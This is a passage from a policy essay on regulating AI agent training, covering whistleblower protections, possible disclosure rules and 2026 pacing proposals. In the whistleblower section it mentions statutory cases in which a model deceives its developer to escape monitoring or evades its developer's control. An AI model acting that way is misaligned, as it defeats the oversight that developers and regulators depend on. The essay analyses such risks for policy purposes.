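| EU AI Act | training compute, then a judgement about ability and tools | general-purpose model; its autonomy is a matter for the Commission |
| SB 53 | training compute | too small to be a frontier model |
| Bengio and colleagues | training, ability and use together | goal-directed, but with few available actions |
| Aguirre | ability, including what a small change would add | arguably strong in autonomy already |

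### What may an employee report?

Whistleblower laws matter here because an employee is often the only person outside management who knows what a company is training. At the end of 2026, California and the EU had reporting systems, but the main US federal proposal was still a bill.

SB 53 gives its strongest protection to a "covered employee", someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". Such incidents include harm from a catastrophic risk and certain cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring. An evaluator might qualify. An engineer who maintains the RL software, builds environments or prepares data probably would not, unless the job also included safety work. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility.

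A covered employee may report to the state's Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible person inside the company. The employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the developer has violated SB 53 or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety because of a catastrophic risk. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than a billion dollars of damage, in a single incident. The model must also do one of a few listed things, such as evade its developer's control. Large developers must also offer an anonymous internal channel, where the employee needs only to believe in good faith that the information indicates such a danger or violation.

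Other employees keep their rights under California's general whistleblower law, which protects people who report violations of the law. An infrastructure engineer could therefore report that a company had broken SB 53. But the whistleblower law would offer less help to an engineer who believed that a lawful training run was dangerous.

The U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025) was introduced in the Senate on 15 May 2025. LegisLetter's tracking page, *S. 1792*, lists its referral to committee that day as the latest step. Unless Congress passes it, the bill will lapse when the session ends in early January 2027. As introduced, it would protect workers who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation of federal law involving AI, or a failure to respond to a substantial and specific danger from it. Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection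 Act*, found that the bill could leave out evaluators contracted to test frontier models and employees who report violations of state AI law. The state-law gap matters because the states have written most of the American rules on frontier models. A separate discussion draft, the Office of Rep. Obernolte's *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026), also has a section against retaliation.

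The EU's channel is open to far more people. *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool* (Pingen, 2026) lists employees, contractors, shareholders and members of management bodies. They can anonymously report harmful practices or other violations of the AI Act (European Commission, *AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). When the channel opened in November 2025, people who used it did not yet have legal protection. Protection under the EU's Whistleblower Directive begins on 2 August 2026 (Creatives Unite, *Commission launches Whistleblower Tool for AI Act*, 2025). The directive requires people to have had reasonable grounds to believe the information was true when they reported it.

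| | SB 53 | AI Whistleblower Protection Act | EU channel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Status, December 2026 | law | bill in committee at last record | open, with legal protection since August |
| Who | safety staff; others under general law | AI workers, with gaps for outside evaluators | people professionally connected to a provider |
| What | catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53 | federal violations or serious danger | violations of the AI Act |
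| Belief required | reasonable cause, or good faith internally | reasonable belief | reasonable grounds |

SB 53, the AI Act and the federal bill don't make agent training reportable in itself, and none of them prohibits starting it. New York and Illinois have also passed laws on frontier AI. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes these laws as built, like California's, around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting.

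SB 53 does leave one indirect route. Large developers must publish a safety framework, and failing to comply with it is a violation. Suppose a company promised in its framework not to train any model with live internet access until a safety team had assessed the risk. An engineer who found a training run with the network restrictions switched off could have reasonable cause to believe that the company had broken the law, without deciding whether the model was an agent. Even an engineer outside the safety team could report it. But this works only if the company has made such a promise, and it can change its framework if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

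### What "reasonable cause to believe" can settle

A reasonable-cause standard protects employees who report without proof, even if they turn out to be wrong. This helps most when the facts are hidden. If a law had required companies to announce any training on web browsing, an OpenAI employee who in May 2024 had seen the "deep-research" dataset, but not the training logs, might have had reasonable cause to think that such training was under way.

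The standard helps much less when people know the facts but disagree about the word, as with RLEF. If a law had required companies to report "agent training" without defining it, an engineer on that project would not have known whether to report. A court might protect an engineer who reasonably read the term to include RLEF, but it might also accept that a colleague who read it to exclude RLEF had acted reasonably, so the company would still not know what the law required.

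SB 53's main protection avoids this problem by referring to danger, but danger is also hard to judge, because the employee must connect today's training run to a possible incident that kills or injures dozens of people or causes a billion dollars of damage. Knowing that a model can open files and run tests is not enough. SB 53 does ease the employee's burden in court after a company retaliates. Once the employee shows that the report probably contributed to the punishment, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have done the same without the report.

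### Three facts that companies could disclose

SB 53 contains useful criteria for judging definitions. Every year, starting by January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update terms such as "frontier model". It must consider whether developers can tell before training that a definition applies to them, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. The same criteria can help compare three facts that a law might require companies to disclose.

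| Disclosure | Known before training? | Simple to determine? | Verifiable from outside? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest training horizon | yes, from the turn limit | yes, once the law defines a turn | with access to settings and logs |
| Permitted actions | yes, from the sandbox's design | only if the list covers effects as well as tools | partly, by testing the sandbox |
| Compute spent in environments | only as an estimate | no, because tasks share machines | partly, from computing records |

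A law could require notice of any training in which a model can act, receive an outside result and act again more than ten times in an episode. An environment builder could tell whether the rule applied by checking one setting. The rule would cover WebGPT and the Nebius model but not RLEF.

The rule would also be easy to avoid. A model can write a script with a hundred commands and run it in one turn. A company could split a long episode into short ones at the points where the model summarizes its work, or count each call to the model as a separate episode, as some training systems already do in their records. The rule would therefore have to count turns across the whole task. If it applied only to RL, it would also miss Kimi-Dev's final stage, which used imitation. Extending it to training on recorded trajectories would close that gap but create more paperwork for anyone who fine-tunes a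 model on public data.

**Permitted actions.** A company could instead disclose what the model can change during training, which corresponds to what Bengio and colleagues call affordances. This relates more directly to harm than the number of turns does, because one payment from a real account can do more harm than fifty edits to a temporary file. The disclosure would make Composer's training on customers' sessions easy to identify.

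Besides listing tools, the disclosure would have to describe the limits around each one, such as its network access, passwords and spending permissions, because a single command-line tool can delete a file, send a message or start another program. Those details could help an attacker, so companies would probably want to keep some of them secret. SB 53 already lets companies redact published documents to protect cybersecurity and trade secrets. This rule would also not cover training in temporary containers, such as DeepSWE's, although a model can learn skills there and later use them where mistakes have lasting effects.

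**Compute spent in environments.** Governments already use compute thresholds, so a separate count for agent environments might seem a natural addition. The European Commission (2025) gave training compute its own annex in its guidelines on general-purpose models. But a model can need very little compute to become an agent. Kimi-Dev's 100 trajectories contained about 8 million tokens. With 72 billion weights and six operations per weight for each token, one pass over them takes

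6 × 72 billion × 8 million ≈ 3.5 × 10¹⁸ operations

That is about one part in 29 million of SB 53's threshold. A limit low enough to catch it would catch almost any experiment.

Aguirre's proposed accounting gives a very different answer because it adds the compute behind any AI-generated training data, including the compute used to train the model that produced it. Kimi-Dev's total would include all the compute used to train Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which wrote the 100 trajectories. The method therefore counts the much larger amount of compute on which the small final step depended. But Moonshot could not have calculated the total without figures from Anthropic, and the same method would add Claude's training compute to the total for a chatbot that had imitated a few of Claude's recipes.

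A count of operations also doesn't show what the model was doing. Kimi-Dev's RL used many sandboxes to test single answers, so a careless definition of "environment" would include that training. A law that counted only GPU operations would leave out those on the ordinary processors that run most of a sandbox's software.

Of the three, permitted actions would be the most informative to a regulator about immediate risk, and the training horizon would be the easiest to check. Disclosing both would cover more cases than disclosing either alone, and neither disclosure would need the word "agent".

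How much a misclassification matters depends on what the law requires once a training run reaches ten turns. If the company must file a form, wrongly including a harmless puzzle game wastes an afternoon. If it must stop the run, it has a strong reason to choose nine turns or hide the tenth inside a script. A rough threshold therefore works much better for a notice requirement than for a ban. But if nearly every leading developer trains over long episodes, the forms will be mostly alike, and the regulator will learn more from changes in them than from the fact that a company filed one.

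### What the 2026 pacing proposals would regulate

The best-known proposals of 2026 mainly use a criterion other than whether a system is an agent. In July, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter is about AI systems that speed up the creation of more powerful ones, whether or not anyone calls them agents.

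Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, was more specific in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026). He opposes a general pause, but his plan would require frontier companies to assess risks, allow outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. It would also let the government block risky training and make companies wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much stronger model to help build the next one.

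Lawmakers in California introduced bills with similar aims on 7 December. Mowshowitz (2026) describes two of them in *RTFB*. AB 1 would toughen SB 53, lower its compute threshold to 10²⁵ operations and place evaluators inside companies. It would also treat recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems, as a catastrophic risk. SB 27 would limit the share of computing power that companies use for AI research and development, and would make them wait before using new models for that work. Both bills are at the start of the legislative process. Three weeks earlier, Moses (2026) pointed out in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that California had no binding safety standard that a frontier model must meet before release.

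A waiting period is easier to apply than a ban on agent training because an engineer can find out when a model finished training and whether it has permission to edit the code for the next one. Other parts of the pacing proposals are as vague as the word "agent". Someone would have to decide when a model is "much stronger", and whether correcting one line of a training program counts as helping to build its successor. A limit on the share of compute used for research would require companies to separate research from ordinary product work, although the same coding agent may do both in an afternoon.

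Evaluators inside a company would make it harder for the company to avoid a rule by dividing the work. An engineer may see only the training software, the environments or the data, whereas an evaluator with broad access could compare all three. This would not settle what "agent" means. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, makes a related case for independent checks. The law lets companies design their own precautions because they hold much of the technical expertise, but public bodies need to be able to verify what the companies claim.

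### The case against a line at training

A strong objection to restricting agent training is that useful coding tools, such as codex-1 and Composer, depend on that training. Aguirre's examples of Tool AI include "advanced coding assistants". A ban on long training episodes could therefore remove some of the tools Aguirre wants to keep.

*Engineering the future*, the essay's chapter on Tool AI, puts more weight on control than on training history. It argues that people should stay closely involved in what a system does and make the key decisions themselves. Where a system does act autonomously, its developers should guarantee limits on what it can do and give a justified numerical estimate of the chance of failure. By this standard, a coding model trained over 300 turns could still be a tool if a programmer had to approve each important action. If the same model were connected to a company's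 servers with no one watching, its developers would need to provide those guarantees.

The objection is weaker as a claim that no coding tool could be useful without agent training. With one attempt per task, Kimi-Dev's fixed workflow did about as well as its agent, although the workflow could not recover from choosing the wrong file. A restriction would probably leave programmers with helpful tools that are worse at long, open-ended work. Companies could also replace RL with imitation of an existing agent, so the restriction might change the training method more than the resulting tools.

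Regulating only deployment would avoid much of this burden, but it would not cover agents that companies use only internally. Under SB 53, a company "deploys" a model by making it available to a third party. A laboratory could therefore train an agent and have it write the code for the next model without deploying the agent. SB 53 separately requires large developers to assess catastrophic risk from internal use and send summaries to the state, normally every three months. An engineer who knew that such a developer was using an agent this way and had never sent a summary would have a possible violation to report.
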